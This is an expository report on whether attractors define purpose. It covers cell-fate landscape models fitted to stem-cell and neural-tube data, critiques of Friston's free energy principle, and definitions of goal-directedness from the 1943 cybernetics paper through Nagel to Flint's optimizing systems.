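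For the bright curve in a coffee cup, the function is the travel time of light, the behaviour variable is the point on the wall where a ray bounces, and the two control factors are the coordinates of a spot on the coffee. A ray reaches that spot from each point of the wall where the travel time is stationary. Near the cusp, three rays reach a spot inside the curve and one reaches a spot outside it. Two rays merge on the curve itself, which makes it bright. Michael Berry and other physicists combined the theorem with the wave theory of light to make numerical predictions as well as describe shapes. Halving the wavelength makes the light at a cusp about 41 per cent brighter relative to its surroundings, compared with about 26 per cent along a smooth part of the curve.

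A light ray in the coffee cup can follow a path of maximal or minimal travel time, and it does not return to that path after a disturbance. This use of Thom's theorem, one of the best supported, therefore involves no attractors, so its success is not evidence that attractors have anything to do with purposes.

### Waddington's hillside as mathematics

A developing cell's fate is the type of cell it becomes. In *Geometry of Gene Regulatory Dynamics* (2021), Rand, Raju and colleagues show when Waddington's ball on a hillside is an accurate picture of how a cell reaches its fate. They rely on mathematics that Stephen Smale developed in the 1960s, well before his harsh review of Zeeman's papers. If the equations for a cell's genes are structurally stable and have finitely many rest points, no cycles and no chaos, then they have a Lyapunov function, a height that decreases along every path. This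 holds under the technical conditions that make those assumptions precise.

The beam's motion followed from its energy, whereas mathematicians construct the cell's height from its motion. Their assumptions guarantee that such a height exists, so its existence is not a discovery about cells, and a biologist cannot use the height to explain why a cell moves as it does.

The height also does not determine which valley a cell reaches from a given pass, a gap Guckenheimer had noticed in Thom's theory. Rand and colleagues fill it with a Riemannian metric, a rule for measuring distance at each point, which turns and stretches the slope until it matches the cell's actual direction. This does not work exactly at the rest points, because a cell's chemistry can spiral into one and a gradient system cannot. They have to alter the equations slightly there.

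Sáez, Briscoe and Rand (2022), in *Dynamical landscapes of cell fate decisions*, describe the two simplest ways for a cell of type P to become either A or B:

- In a *binary choice*, the three valleys lie in a row with P in the middle and a pass on each side. A signal makes P's valley merge with one of the passes, and all the cells leave on that side.
- In a *binary flip*, P has only one pass. The path beyond it leads to A or to B, and a signal can swing the path from one to the other while every valley and pass remains. When the path runs close to the divide between A and B, random disturbances send some cells each way.

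The binary choice is related to Thom's butterfly catastrophe. The flip is not on his list of elementary catastrophes, because no equilibrium appears or vanishes when the path switches from one outcome to the other.

### Stem cells from day two to day five

*Statistically derived geometrical landscapes capture principles of decision-making dynamics* (Sáez, Blassberg and colleagues, 2022) fits both landscapes to data from mouse embryonic stem cells in a dish. By the second day the cells resemble the epiblast, an early tissue that can still form every part of the body. Left alone, they become the neural cells that form the brain. Activating the WNT signalling pathway instead turns them into "caudal epiblast", the stock of cells at an embryo's tail end. These then become either spinal cord cells or mesoderm, which goes on to form muscle and vertebrae. FGF, another signal, also affects which cell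 types form.

The researchers measured five marker proteins in individual cells under 23 signalling conditions, at seven time points each. They treated each cluster of similar cells as an attractor and calculated the share of cells in each. If a cell did not clearly belong to any cluster, they left it unclassified.

They chose the landscapes by elimination, assuming that the true landscape was on their list. Epiblast cells all left in the same direction under a given signal, and cells that had set off towards the caudal state could turn back if WNT stopped early. Among the simplest landscapes with three attractors, only the binary choice fitted this. Caudal cells instead left at a roughly steady rate and became a mixture of spinal cord and mesoderm, with more mesoderm after longer exposure to WNT. Two landscapes on the list could produce that, and their relevant parts were equivalent, so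 the researchers used a binary flip and joined it to the binary choice at the caudal valley.

The model has 20 adjustable numbers. Eighteen of them set the landscape, which has two parts, each described by two quantities for its shape and one for the speed at which cells move through it. Each of these six quantities changes in proportion to the two signals, so it needs a starting value and one coefficient for each signal. The other two numbers are the amount of noise and the length of WNT exposure after which its effect outlasts the signal. The researchers added this memory effect because the model did not fit without it.

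They fitted the model to the proportions of cells in seven categories, at seven time points under each of seven conditions, which makes 343 numbers. The seven proportions at each time point add up to one, so at most 294 of the numbers can vary independently. The researchers simulated cells with many different parameter values and kept 10,000 parameter sets that nearly reproduced the observed proportions. The simulated proportions varied by about 7 per cent on average among these sets. This measures how much the sets differ from one another, not how well they fit the data.

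With the weights, which Zeeman never had for his dog model, one can calculate the landscape for a combination of signals that nobody has tried. In a later refit, one shape parameter averaged −0.32 with WNT off and FGF on, 0.60 with both on, and −1.95 with WNT on and FGF blocked. Turning WNT off therefore lowers the parameter by 0.92, so with WNT off and FGF blocked it should be −1.95 − 0.92, or −2.87.

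### Predictions that failed and predictions that held

The predictions that the researchers tested had mixed results.

| Experiment | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WNT for 12 hours only | many cells on their way to the caudal state return to epiblast | they did, but more cells than predicted stayed caudal |
| WNT for 12 hours, then two three-hour breaks | about half become brain-type cells and almost none stay caudal | few became brain-type and many stayed caudal |
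| WNT at half the saturating dose from day 3 | too many caudal and mesoderm cells | the spinal cord share was off by 40 per cent |
| WNT and FGF added to brain-type cells on day 4 | they stay brain-type | they did |
| WNT removed and FGF blocked after the cells turn caudal | more become spinal cord, and existing mesoderm stays | both happened, and the effect was stronger after 36 hours of WNT than after 24 |

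The first experiment was one of four conditions that Sáez and colleagues did not use to fit the model. None of the conditions used for fitting had cells returning to epiblast, so the model did more than reproduce its training data. But all four came from the same series of experiments that had guided the choice of landscape, so the test was not fully independent.

After the second experiment, the researchers refitted the model with the new data and found that they had made the caudal valley too unstable. After the third, they replaced the straight line between dose and effect with an S-shaped curve, though their data did not determine the dose at which the curve reaches half its height. Both changes improved the fit, as adding data or parameters usually does. The last two experiments are better evidence because they came after these changes. The first of them tested the prediction that brain-type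 cells do not turn back, which was fairly safe because earlier work had already suggested it. The second used the combination with the value of −2.87, which was not among the conditions used to fit the model.

The researchers kept the geometry and adjusted the numbers whenever something went wrong, but the geometry still rules out some results. A binary choice would have been hard to defend if a steady signal had sent half the epiblast cells to each side, or if brain-type cells had turned caudal without first becoming epiblast again. Thom's predation loop ruled out no comparable results. A stricter test of the cell model would compare it with a simple rule that also uses the measured proportions, such as interpolating between the two nearest conditions.

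Modellers still have freedom in choosing a landscape, as work on the vulva of the worm *C. elegans* shows. A few precursor cells each take one of three fates, depending on a signal from a neighbouring "anchor" cell and on signals they send one another. In 2012, Francis Corson and Eric Siggia modelled this with a landscape that corresponds to an elliptic umbilic. They assumed that the effect of two mutations together was the sum of their separate effects, and according to Rand and colleagues this captured the essential interactions between the genes. But *Quantifying cell transitions in C. elegans with data-fitted landscape models* (2021) fits the same organ with a different geometry, made from a cusp and a flip. Both landscapes have three attractors, so agreement with the final pattern of cells does not show which is right.

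### The neural tube in 2026

The largest landscape so far is in Fontaine, Delás and colleagues (2026), *Dynamic Landscape Analysis of cell fate decisions provides predictive models*. They studied the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, using about 40,000 mouse cells sampled at ten time points. The protein Sonic hedgehog controls these cells' fates, and the researchers mimicked it with a drug. They also measured cells at four doses and fitted the parameters separately for each.

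The researchers then changed the dose partway through. When they added the drug a day late, the model predicted that most cells would become motor neuron progenitors and few would reach a fate called p3, which is roughly what happened. When they removed the drug after a day, the model predicted that many cells would stay in the states typical of no drug, but almost none did. The cells developed as if the drug were still there, and refitting the model gave practically the same parameters as for continuous exposure.

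This failure resembles the memory effect in the stem cells. An experimenter sets the concentration of a chemical in the dish, but the landscape depends on the changes the chemical makes inside the cell, which can persist after the chemical is gone. The real control factor is therefore hidden, as tension was in the prison. In a laboratory, though, researchers can detect these lasting changes by removing the chemical and counting cells a day later.

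Fontaine and colleagues also predicted that cells could reach the p3 fate by two routes, a fast one and a slow one. They tested this with an experiment they had not used to fit the model. They gave the drug a day late, which nearly closed the fast route, and followed the cells for a day longer than before. Cells still reached p3, after passing through the intermediate states of the slow route.

Some of the states may not be attractors. Just after a valley disappears, a cell moves past its former location at a rate of roughly dx/dt = e + x², where e is small and positive. This takes about π/√e units of time, or 31 units when e is 0.01. Biologists who sample during that time will find cells clustered there, although none can settle. To distinguish such a "ghost" from a shallow valley, Fontaine and colleagues look at when cells leave. Cells passing a ghost should leave together in a pulse, whereas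 cells in a valley need a chance disturbance to get out, so they leave at a steady rate. One state, p2, appears to be an attractor at a low dose and only a temporary stage at a high one.

*TrajectoryGeometry suggests cell fate decisions can involve branches rather than bifurcations* (2024) offers another reading of such data, in which cells follow a default route and some turn off it along an extended stretch. The paper notes that a binary flip can accommodate this, which makes the two accounts compatible but also makes the flip harder to refute.

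### Cells that go round in circles

All these models leave out oscillations. Rand and colleagues exclude cycles from the start. They think the theory could include them, but that this would allow many more kinds of bifurcation. They also point out that a regular signal such as the cell cycle would need different mathematics. Sáez, Briscoe and Rand mention that the formation of the body's segments involves oscillations. The stem cell model treats a kind of mesoderm as an end state, but in an embryo this mesoderm goes on to form those segments, so the model stops just before the stage where the gradient picture fails.

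Cycles are hard to detect in these data because researchers usually have to kill cells to measure them, so each sample is a snapshot of different cells. If the cells in one cluster were slowly going round a small cycle, each at a different stage, the share of cells in the cluster would stay constant, just as if they were all at rest. A large cycle might leave a hole in the middle of the cluster, which the usual check for a single peak would probably catch, but a small one would look like noise. Fontaine and colleagues acknowledge that snapshots limit what they can infer about individual cells, and they suggest marking cells and tracing their descendants. This would test the routes between valleys, but seeing a small cycle would require watching the same living cell for hours.

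### Whether a cell decides anything

Biologists say that cells make decisions, commit themselves and have fates, which suggests purpose. Rand and colleagues define a decision as the attractor that a cell eventually reaches after it leaves its current one. This definition doesn't require the cell to represent the alternatives or prefer one of them, so the cardboard disk in Zeeman's machine also makes a decision when it swings from one equilibrium to another.

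Embryology's older terms come closer to describing an aim. Corson and Siggia's *Gene-free methodology for cell fate dynamics during development* (2017) explains that a cell is "committed" when it no longer needs the signals that set its course, and "determined" when other signals cannot divert it. Both terms describe what a cell would do under conditions it has not met, and the test on brain-type cells shows how to check such claims. People also recognise an aim by its persistence when circumstances change. The two routes to p3 add another sign of this kind, because cells reach the same end in different ways, much as Driesch's divided embryos did.

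But the same article refers to a cell's "normal/assigned fate", and a landscape does not show which fate is normal. Biologists learn that from healthy embryos. Sáez and colleagues could produce mostly spinal cord or mostly mesoderm in the dish by changing the length of a WNT treatment, and the model fits either result equally well.

Sáez and colleagues do make one claim about purpose. They found that the caudal valley is shallow, and they suggest that this lets an embryo keep making trunk tissue while holding some uncommitted cells in reserve. The fit shows only that the valley is shallow. To support the claim about purpose, somebody would have to deepen the valley in a living embryo and see whether the trunk stops growing too early, or show that natural selection has kept the valley shallow in other species.

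## The free energy principle, a later theory of purpose from attractors

Biologists who fit landscapes to cells start with measurements and end with a few attractors. The British neuroscientist Karl Friston works in the opposite direction, starting from the fact that a thing persists. He argues that anything that persists will look as if it infers what is happening around it and acts to stay in the states it expects. Friston proposed this free energy principle in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain. His 2013 paper "Life as we know it" extended it to anything with a suitable boundary, including a single cell.

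### From persisting to expecting

Biologists often ask what things must do in order to exist. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, ask instead what things must do if they exist. Their argument has four main steps:

1. A thing that persists keeps returning to a limited range of states, its attracting set. Random disturbances push it away, and its own dynamics bring it back. In the long run it spends a fixed share of its time in each state, and these shares form a probability density, p.
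2. A boundary, called a Markov blanket, separates the thing from its surroundings. In a single cell, the blanket consists of the surface, which the outside world affects, and the protein filaments beneath it, which move the cell. Once one knows the state of the blanket, m, the inside, i, gives no further information about the outside, o. In symbols, p(i, o | m) = p(i | m) p(o | m).
3. Each state of the blanket goes with a most likely internal state and with a range of more and less likely conditions outside. One can therefore treat the internal state as standing for those conditions, much as the height of a mercury column stands for a temperature. Friston calls this a belief.
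4. The dynamics that return the thing to its attracting set change both its internal states and the parts of the blanket that act on the world. Friston interprets the first change as inference and the second as action that keeps the thing where it expects to be.

The surprise of a state x, also called surprisal, is −ln p(x), so rare states have high surprise. In Loren Cobb's noisy version of the cusp, surprise is 2V/s² plus a constant, where V is the potential and s is the strength of the noise. A system that moves towards less surprising states is therefore just moving to lower potential.

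With two or more variables, Friston allows a second kind of motion, which circulates among equally probable states. Take the system

dx/dt = −x + qy

dy/dt = −y − qx

with random pushes of equal strength added to both equations. For every q, the long-run density is the same round hill centred on zero. When q is zero, the system tends to move straight towards the centre, and when q is large, it spirals in. Friston's theory can thus describe oscillations, which a gradient system cannot have. But it also follows that the states a thing usually occupies do not determine how it moves.

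### Free energy and a cold lizard

An animal cannot observe the outside world directly. Let q(o) be the probabilities it assigns to the possible conditions outside. In the simplest version, its free energy is

F = −ln p(m) + D

D = Σ q(o) ln[q(o)/p(o | m)]

The first term of F is the surprise of the blanket's state. In Friston's latest formula, this term also includes the internal states. The divergence, D, measures how far the animal's belief is from the correct probabilities. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than surprise.

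Suppose a lizard spends 90 per cent of its time in warm places. A sensor in its skin signals "warm" 90 per cent of the time in a warm place and 20 per cent of the time in a cold one, so it signals "cold" 17 per cent of the time overall.

| Situation | Surprise | Divergence | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor signals "cold", but the lizard still thinks there is a 10% chance that the place is cold | 1.77 | 0.32 | 2.09 |
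| The lizard raises that chance to the correct 47% | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |
| It moves, the sensor signals "warm", and it lowers the chance to 2% | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |

The lizard can reduce the divergence by changing its belief, and the surprise by moving. But in their 2022 account, Friston and colleagues define the belief as the correct probabilities, so the divergence is always zero. Free energy then equals surprise, and saying that the lizard minimises it means only that the lizard tends to return to its usual states.

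The term "free energy" comes from physics, where it means the energy available to do work, such as pushing a piston. According to *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025), Friston often conflated this quantity with the free energy in his own theory in his early writings. He and his colleagues now say that the two are different.

The lizard also shows why expecting is a poor substitute for wanting. Its 90 per cent depends on its habitat as well as on the animal. In a cage with no warm spot, it will soon spend all its time in the cold, and a cold signal will eventually stop being surprising. On a strict reading of the theory, the lizard now expects to be cold, even if it spends the day scratching at the glass. A modeller can keep the old 90 per cent, but only by assuming what the lizard wants rather than deriving it from the lizard's persistence.

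### Steps that fail

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) divided the 2013 argument into six steps and concluded that three of them do not hold in general. They first showed that the inside and the outside can be statistically dependent given the blanket even if they never influence each other directly, and that they can be independent given the blanket even if they do. Friston had assumed that the absence of direct influence guaranteed this independence.

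One of their counterexamples has four variables: the outside, a sensor, an action and the inside. The inside and the outside affect each other only through the sensor and the action. Yet their figures imply that the inside and the outside still have a correlation of about 0.15 among moments when the sensor and the action have the same values. This can happen because earlier values of the sensor and the action affected both sides, and the present values do not determine what those earlier values were.

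Biehl and colleagues also disproved a lemma central to the argument. Friston had claimed that there is always a belief, fixed by the internal state alone, whose free energy the system's motion lowers. They constructed systems for which no such belief exists.

Even where such a belief exists, it can be wrong. Friston had reasoned that because the divergence has zero slope, it is at its minimum and the belief is correct. But the slope is also zero on a plateau, which can be at any height. Biehl and colleagues gave an example in which the divergence can be arbitrarily large.

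In later papers, Friston and his co-authors assign the belief to the *most likely* internal state for a given blanket instead of the actual one. Biehl and colleagues called this a different proposal, and their counterexamples to the lemma do not apply to it. However, the most likely internal state depends only on the blanket, so it cannot contain more information about the outside than the blanket does. It is then unclear why the belief should be assigned to the internal state.

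### Averages that mislead

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined how often the required conditions hold in the simplest systems that could have all the necessary features. These systems are linear and noisy, with only weak influences between their parts. To a first approximation they have a Markov blanket, but a more exact calculation shows that most do not. The exceptions are special arrangements and combinations of values that happen to cancel.

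This derivation also requires that no circulating motion link the inside, the blanket and the outside. In these systems, that means the parts must influence each other equally strongly in both directions. Living things seldom meet this condition. For example, sunlight warms a lizard's skin, but the skin has no comparable effect on the sun.

Aguilera and colleagues raised another problem that would remain even if all these conditions held. Friston's derivation, on one reading, equates the average speed of a quantity with the speed at which its average changes. A small system like the one in their appendix shows how different these can be. Let y be the outside and m the blanket, with equal noise in both:

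dy/dt = −y + 2m

dm/dt = −m − y

Apart from the noise, this system spirals in to zero. In the long run, the average y for a given m is m/5, so when m is 1, the average y is 0.2. At those moments m is falling at an average speed of 1.2, so the estimate of y, m/5, is falling at 0.24. The average speed of y is −0.2 + 2 = 1.8, which seems to carry y away from zero, so someone who knew only that speed would get even the direction of the estimate's change wrong.

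Friston and his co-authors had already suggested a weaker reading, in which the system only looks as if it performs inference on average. Aguilera and colleagues replied that this helps little, because the average for a given blanket state ignores how the system got there. They compared it to saying that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which hardly helps predict what one animal will do next.

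### Histories instead of states

Friston's allies accepted much of this. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) agreed that Aguilera and colleagues had found an ambiguity, but argued that they had misinterpreted surprise, free energy and their minima. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) called the critics' derivations largely correct but not fatal to the principle. He granted that the version based on states is inappropriate for certain simple systems, and conjectured that a version based on paths would restore the principle's explanatory power.

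A path is a system's whole history over some period. Friston and colleagues show that if the inside and the outside do not influence each other directly, and independent noise acts on each part, then their histories are independent given the blanket's history and the starting states. This deals with the counterexample of Biehl and colleagues, because the correlation of 0.15 came from events that the blanket's full history records but its present state does not.

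The drawback of this repair is that the independence follows almost directly from the assumption that the two sides do not directly influence each other, and it needs no attracting set. Friston and colleagues treat the absence of direct influence as necessary and sufficient for something to exist as a distinguishable thing. The middle of a stone meets this condition, since the weather reaches it only through the surface, so meeting the condition is not evidence that an animal has purposes.

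By 2024 the principle's defenders were describing it more as a method. In *An approach to non-equilibrium statistical physics using variational Bayesian inference*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2024) presented it as a way to model coupled objects, and argued that it is more tractable than working explicitly with the underlying random dynamics. *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) still makes the stronger claim that minimising free energy is "a physical necessity" for any system that persists as a distinguishable entity. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), an engineering paper, also continues to rely on a steady-state density and a Markov blanket.

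Some recent critics treat the principle as an idealisation. *Response to Karl Friston*, part of an online exchange, compares it to Galileo's law that a ball rolling down one slope will climb another to the height at which it started. Friction keeps any real ball from quite doing this, but an experimenter can polish the slopes and watch the ball climb higher. In the linear systems, the nearest equivalent is to weaken the influences between the parts, which improves the blanket but leaves an organism that hardly interacts with its surroundings.

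Checking the conditions in a more realistic system is hard. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) considers a simulation of two reacting chemicals in which spots form and divide. Although everything about the simulation is known, its steady-state density is a function of about 2.1 million variables. The paper also describes the "Markov blanket trick" objection, which is that if a modeller may choose the blanket afterwards, almost any dynamics can count as inference, making the claim hard to falsify.

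The philosopher Kathryn Nave rejects the free energy principle as an account of life and autonomy. According to Brain Inspired's *How Life Gets its Meaning and Intelligence*, she prefers an approach called closure of constraints, in which the parts of an organism produce and maintain one another. For example, the heart pumps blood to the lungs, which supply it with oxygen. This approach separates a lizard from a stone better than a Markov blanket does, because a stone, unlike a lizard, does not have to rebuild its surface to keep existing.

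### The principle and the models

Mel Andrews, a philosopher of science, thinks much of this argument rests on a mistake about what kind of thing the principle is. *The math is not the territory* (Andrews 2021) distinguishes a model's structure, which is its mathematics, from its construal, which is what a scientist takes the mathematics to represent. For example, the equations Alfred Lotka wrote down for a chemical reaction in 1910 have the same structure as those Vito Volterra used in 1926 to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had flourished when fishing almost stopped during the First World War. But their construals differ, so data on fish catches could not have refuted Lotka's claims about chemicals.

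Andrews proposes that "the free energy principle" should mean only the structure. On this view it is an empty formalism, so asking whether it is true of brains is a category error. A scientist who adds a construal has what Andrews calls an "FEP model" and must test it against evidence. Friston and colleagues take a similar view. They compare the principle to the principle of least action in physics, from which no one can learn how to throw a ball, and say that a researcher makes a falsifiable claim only by committing to a specific model.

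The blog post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* makes the same distinction more harshly. It calls the principle itself an unfalsifiable tautology, but treats a particular hypothesis about the cortex and thalamus as substantive because it may be true or false.

Andrews is right that no experiment on lizards could refute a piece of mathematics, but mathematics can still be wrong, as Biehl and colleagues showed about the lemma of 2013. If the principle is only a formalism and makes no claim about the world, it cannot show that living things *must* infer or act in any particular way, and a successful model of eye movements is not evidence for it. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022, revised 2025) nevertheless argue in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to accuse users of the principle of confusing a model with reality.

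### How far the likeness to catastrophe theory goes

The comparison with catastrophe theory is this report's own. Friston infers what a thing expects from the states it usually occupies. This is circular in the same way as Zeeman's inferring attractors in the brain from stable moods. Thom and Friston also each granted that no experiment could falsify his general theory.

Critics of catastrophe theory in the 1970s accepted Thom's theorem, but Friston's critics found errors in the derivation of the free energy principle. The principle therefore had weaker mathematical support in 2013 than catastrophe theory had in 1976. Thom's theorem also rules out some observations in optics, but it is hard to name any observation that the free energy principle rules out.

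The theories also differ in how they treat stable states. Thom classified the ways these states appear and vanish as conditions change. The state-based version of Friston's theory assumes a steady state, so it is better suited to a lizard keeping warm than to an embryo, which never returns to an earlier stage.

Unlike Zeeman's dog model, Friston's theory includes the world outside the animal. A free energy model of a fleeing dog can include the gate, the garden and a gap in the hedge, and can predict that the dog will try the gap if someone shuts the gate. The modeller has to supply these features and the assumption that the dog prefers to be far away. An experimenter could then shut the gate and test whether the model predicts the dog's route better than a simple rule such as "take the shortest open path".

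## Defining a goal or an optimizer by what a system converges to

With Friston's principle, the modeller still has to specify what an animal wants. Since the 1940s, engineers and philosophers have looked for a definition of a goal that doesn't require this and applies equally to dogs, torpedoes and trees. Most of their definitions are versions of one idea, that a system has a goal if it reaches the same outcome from many starting points and despite interference. Two of the best known, from 1943 and 1950, predate catastrophe theory. A third appeared in 1977, during the dispute over Zeeman's models, and a fourth in 2020.

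### Signals from the goal

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* in 1943. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The paper called behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A torpedo that seeks its target qualifies. A clock does not, because its hands have no final position to reach, and neither does a gun, because someone can fire it at random.

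They admitted that this was "relatively vague", since people may interpret almost anything as directed to a goal. Their narrower and more exact notion, teleological behaviour, requires negative feedback, in which the object keeps receiving signals from the goal and the remaining error controls what it does next. A snake's strike at a frog is too fast for this, so they classed it as purposeful but not teleological. (Elsewhere in the paper they wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which does not fit the snake example.) On this account the present error causes the behaviour, so nothing in the future has to act on the present.

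Feedback does not guarantee that a machine will reach its target. Suppose a machine measures its error at each step and corrects by g times that amount, so that the next error is (1 − g) times the last. With g = 0.5, an error of 8 shrinks to 4, 2 and 1. With g = 2.5, it becomes −12, then 18, then −27, and the machine overshoots its target by more each time. Rosenblueth and his co-authors compared this with patients with cerebellar damage, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their lips. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control such feedback, a claim physiologists could test.

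A machine with g = 2.5 therefore has a goal by the feedback definition, although it converges to nothing. A marble in a bowl converges to the bottom but has no goal by this definition, because it receives no signal from the bottom. The 1943 paper also excludes the marble because only "active" behaviour can be purposeful, meaning the object must supply the energy itself. A marble rolls back with the energy of the push that displaced it. Later definitions mostly dropped the signal and energy requirements and kept convergence.

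### Matching the response to the circumstances

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff defined purposive behaviour by a pattern among events that he called directive correlation. An earlier event, which could have gone several ways, affects both an animal's later circumstances and its response. The response is directively correlated with the circumstances if each version of the circumstances comes with a response that leads to a certain outcome, and mismatched pairs of circumstances and response would not have led to it. That outcome is the goal of the response.

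Suppose someone shuts either the garden gate or the side door, never both, and a frightened dog sees which. If the dog runs to whichever exit is open, its route matches the state of the exits, and in either case the other route would have left it trapped. Escape is then the goal. A dog that always ran to the gate would sometimes escape, but its route would not be correlated with which exit was open.

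Sommerhoff required the mismatched pairs to be physically possible. The dog could have run to the shut gate, whereas a marble at a given point in a bowl can be subject only to the force that the slope produces there. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby rewrote the definition in terms of sets, according to the 1958 and 1959 entries in his journal indexed under *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*.

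### Nagel and the marble

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the best-known version in lectures published in 1977. He said goal-directed behaviour is *plastic*, meaning the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points, and *persistent*, meaning the system adjusts, within limits, to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. In the terms used so far, behaviour is plastic if the system's basin of attraction is broad, and persistent if the system returns to the attractor after disturbances that leave it inside the basin.

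If convergence were enough to define a goal or an optimizer, a marble settling in a bowl would count as both goal-directed and an optimizer. Nagel conceded that without a further condition "the designation would apply to well nigh all processes", which would make it useless. He therefore required the variables to be independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. *Телеология и Живот*, a Bulgarian article on Nagel, connects this condition with Sommerhoff's. Nagel's example was the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning arms spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the steam. When the governor is disconnected, any spread of the arms can occur at any engine speed, so the correction depends on how the parts are joined and not on a law of nature alone.

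Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tried several readings of this condition and found a counterexample or a fatal difficulty for each. If a goal-directed system needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies as goal-directed, because gravity and the temperature of the rubber both affect it. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. Nagel's own reading, that the system's structure must bring about the balance, lets in a marble in a bowl, because the marble's return to the middle also depends on how the parts are arranged and would not happen if the bowl were shattered.

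In Bedau's view, this definition leaves out value. He imagined an animal whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The marble moves exactly as any other marble does, but its return to the bottom is good for the animal, so the organ has a function. He concluded that a system's dynamics cannot determine whether it has a goal. Aristotle raised the same difficulty when he objected to calling death an end.

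The organ example is persuasive because nothing about the marble's motion changes. But value alone does not pick out the right cases. A moth gains nothing from circling a lamp, and a person may work persistently to ruin himself. Bedau could say that the moth's steering is usually good for moths, but then the benefit explains why moths have the mechanism, and one still has to examine the moth to find out what it is flying towards.

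### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint, a researcher on AI safety, went back to convergence with a different aim. He wanted to know what a program that solves an optimization problem has in common with a team of people building a house. In *The ground of optimization* (Flint 2020) he defined an optimizing system by three conditions:

1. The system has "a tendency to evolve towards one of a set of configurations", which he calls the target configuration set.
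2. It does so from any configuration in a larger set, the basin of attraction.
3. It "continues to exhibit this tendency with respect to the same target configuration set" despite perturbations.

The target set has to be small compared with the basin. The system is the whole physical arrangement, including the builders, their bricks and their food. Flint did not ask which part is the optimizer, and thought the question often has no answer. He applied the definition to a series of cases.

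| System | Optimizing? | Flint's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A ball in a valley | yes, weakly | it reaches the bottom from anywhere in the valley |
| The same ball with a robot that wants it at the bottom | yes, more strongly | the robot can lift the ball over a barrier |
| A growing tree | yes | it grows to full size even after someone cuts it down to the base |
| Billiard balls in motion | no | moving one ball changes where they all come to rest |
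| A satellite in orbit | no | after a push it stays in its new orbit |
| Water in a capped bottle | no | the target set is as large as the basin, and spilled water does not return |
| The whole universe | no, or extremely weakly | nearly all possible configurations are already in the target set |

Daniel Filan had proposed the bottle as a challenge to earlier definitions, because its cap keeps water in a small set of places, yet nobody would call the cap an optimizer. He had also asked whether a man's liver optimizes the man's bank balance, since the man could not earn money without it. Flint replied that the man and the economy together are an optimizing system and that the liver is a necessary part of it, as a fuel pump is of a moving car.

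Most of these verdicts match common sense, but some, including the one on the billiard balls, depend on the choice of target set. Flint counts changes in velocity as perturbations of the ball in the valley, so a configuration includes velocities. If spin is ignored, 16 balls on a table have 64 coordinates, two for position and two for velocity each. Friction brings the 32 velocity coordinates to zero from any start, and does so again after any push. "All balls at rest" is therefore a tiny target set with an enormous basin, and the billiard table satisfies all three conditions. The bottle can satisfy them too, because the water settles at the bottom again after shaking, and "water lying still at the bottom" is a much smaller set than "water anywhere in the bottle".

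Flint rejects the satellite, but later gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a repeating path that attracts its neighbours. The rejection is right, because an ideal satellite has a different closed orbit for every starting height, and none of them attracts the others.

A basin can also be easy to misjudge. Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by moving downhill on the function (x² − 2)². He wrote that it reaches the root from any number the computer can store and recovers if someone overwrites its current estimate. Each step changes x to x − 0.004x(x² − 2), which gives the following results.

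| Starting estimate | Where the program ends |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 |
| 0 | it stops at once, at 0 |
| −1 | −1.414 |
| 20 | −1.414 |
| 22 | 1.414 |
| 30 | the estimates grow until the program fails |

The function has a second minimum at −√2, its slope is zero at 0, and each step overshoots when the estimate is far away, so the program does not reach √2 from every starting estimate. This mistake in the example does not damage the definition, which applies well to starting estimates between 0 and about 15.8. But if an author can misdescribe the basin of ten lines of code, nobody should be confident about the basin of a building site without many trials.

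### Which set is the target?

The billiard table shows that a system may converge to more than one thing. A simpler system shows how general the difficulty is. Let

dx/dt = −(x − s)

where x is the temperature of a room and s is a constant, say 20 degrees. From a starting temperature x₀, the solution is

x = s + (x₀ − s)e⁻ᵗ

so x approaches s from anywhere, and approaches it again after any push. A room that starts at 10 degrees enters the range from 19 to 21 after 2.3 units of time and then stays there. It enters the range from 15 to 40 after 0.7 units, and stays there too. The same is true of every range with s inside it, whether or not s is in the middle. Each of these ranges satisfies Flint's conditions, so convergence alone does not tell anyone which of them is the goal. One householder may want to be comfortable at 20 degrees, and another may only want to keep the pipes from freezing.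 Their heaters can obey the same equation.

The obvious repair is to take the smallest set that the system converges to, which here is the single point s. This makes the target unique, but it gives the second householder a goal she does not have. It also depends on which variables one includes. Suppose that the heater's casing settles 30 degrees above the room:

dy/dt = −(y − x − 30)

The smallest set is now the pair x = 20, y = 50. Someone who records only the casing's temperature will conclude that the system aims at 50 degrees. Nothing in the equations shows that the room's temperature is the goal and the hot casing is a side effect.

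In real rooms, doors open and people come and go. If random pushes of strength 1 act on x, it never settles. In the long run, it spends 84 per cent of its time within one degree of s and 99.5 per cent within two. x no longer has a smallest set that it reaches and stays in, so the modeller has to decide how much of its time x must spend in a set for that set to count as the goal.

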